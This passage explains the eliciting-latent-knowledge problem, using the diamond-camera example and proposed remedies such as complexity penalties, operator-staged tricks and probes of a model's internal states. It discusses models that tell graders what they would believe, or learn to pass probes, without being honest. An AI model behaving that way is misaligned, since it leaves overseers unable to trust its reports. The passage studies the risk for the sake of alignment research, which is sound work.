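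The theorem about perfect feedback shows that a dishonest model is possible, but not how likely one is. Its assumption of indifference is also questionable, because real training methods favour some solutions over others. Reporting a fact the model has already worked out might take less computation than simulating a person, in which case a penalty on complexity would favour honesty. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the reply of the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem. If the system represented the diamond as a vast number of separate atoms, translating its knowledge into human terms could be more complicated than predicting what a person would think.

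Developers could also include cases that would fool an ordinary grader and have someone with inside knowledge label them. In the diamond example, an operator could stage thefts and record whether the diamond was safe, whatever the camera showed. A model that simulated an ordinary viewer would then lose reward. The Alignment Research Center worried that the model might learn to simulate the operator instead, and would fail on tricks that the operator couldn't think of.

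A third reply is to reward more than behaviour. The impossibility result covers training that depends only on what a model does, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching feedback based on a model's internal states. That would need much more reliable probes than researchers have now. It might also recreate the problem, since a probe that was right throughout training could be wrong elsewhere, and a model might learn to pass the probe instead of being honest.

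The danger is smaller for questions whose answers eventually become public. A grader can wait for the repair to finish and count the days instead of relying on a manual, so a model that predicts the grader's verdict is predicting how long the repair takes. The verdict could still be wrong if someone falsified the records. But many questions never get such a check, including whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for any reviewer to find.
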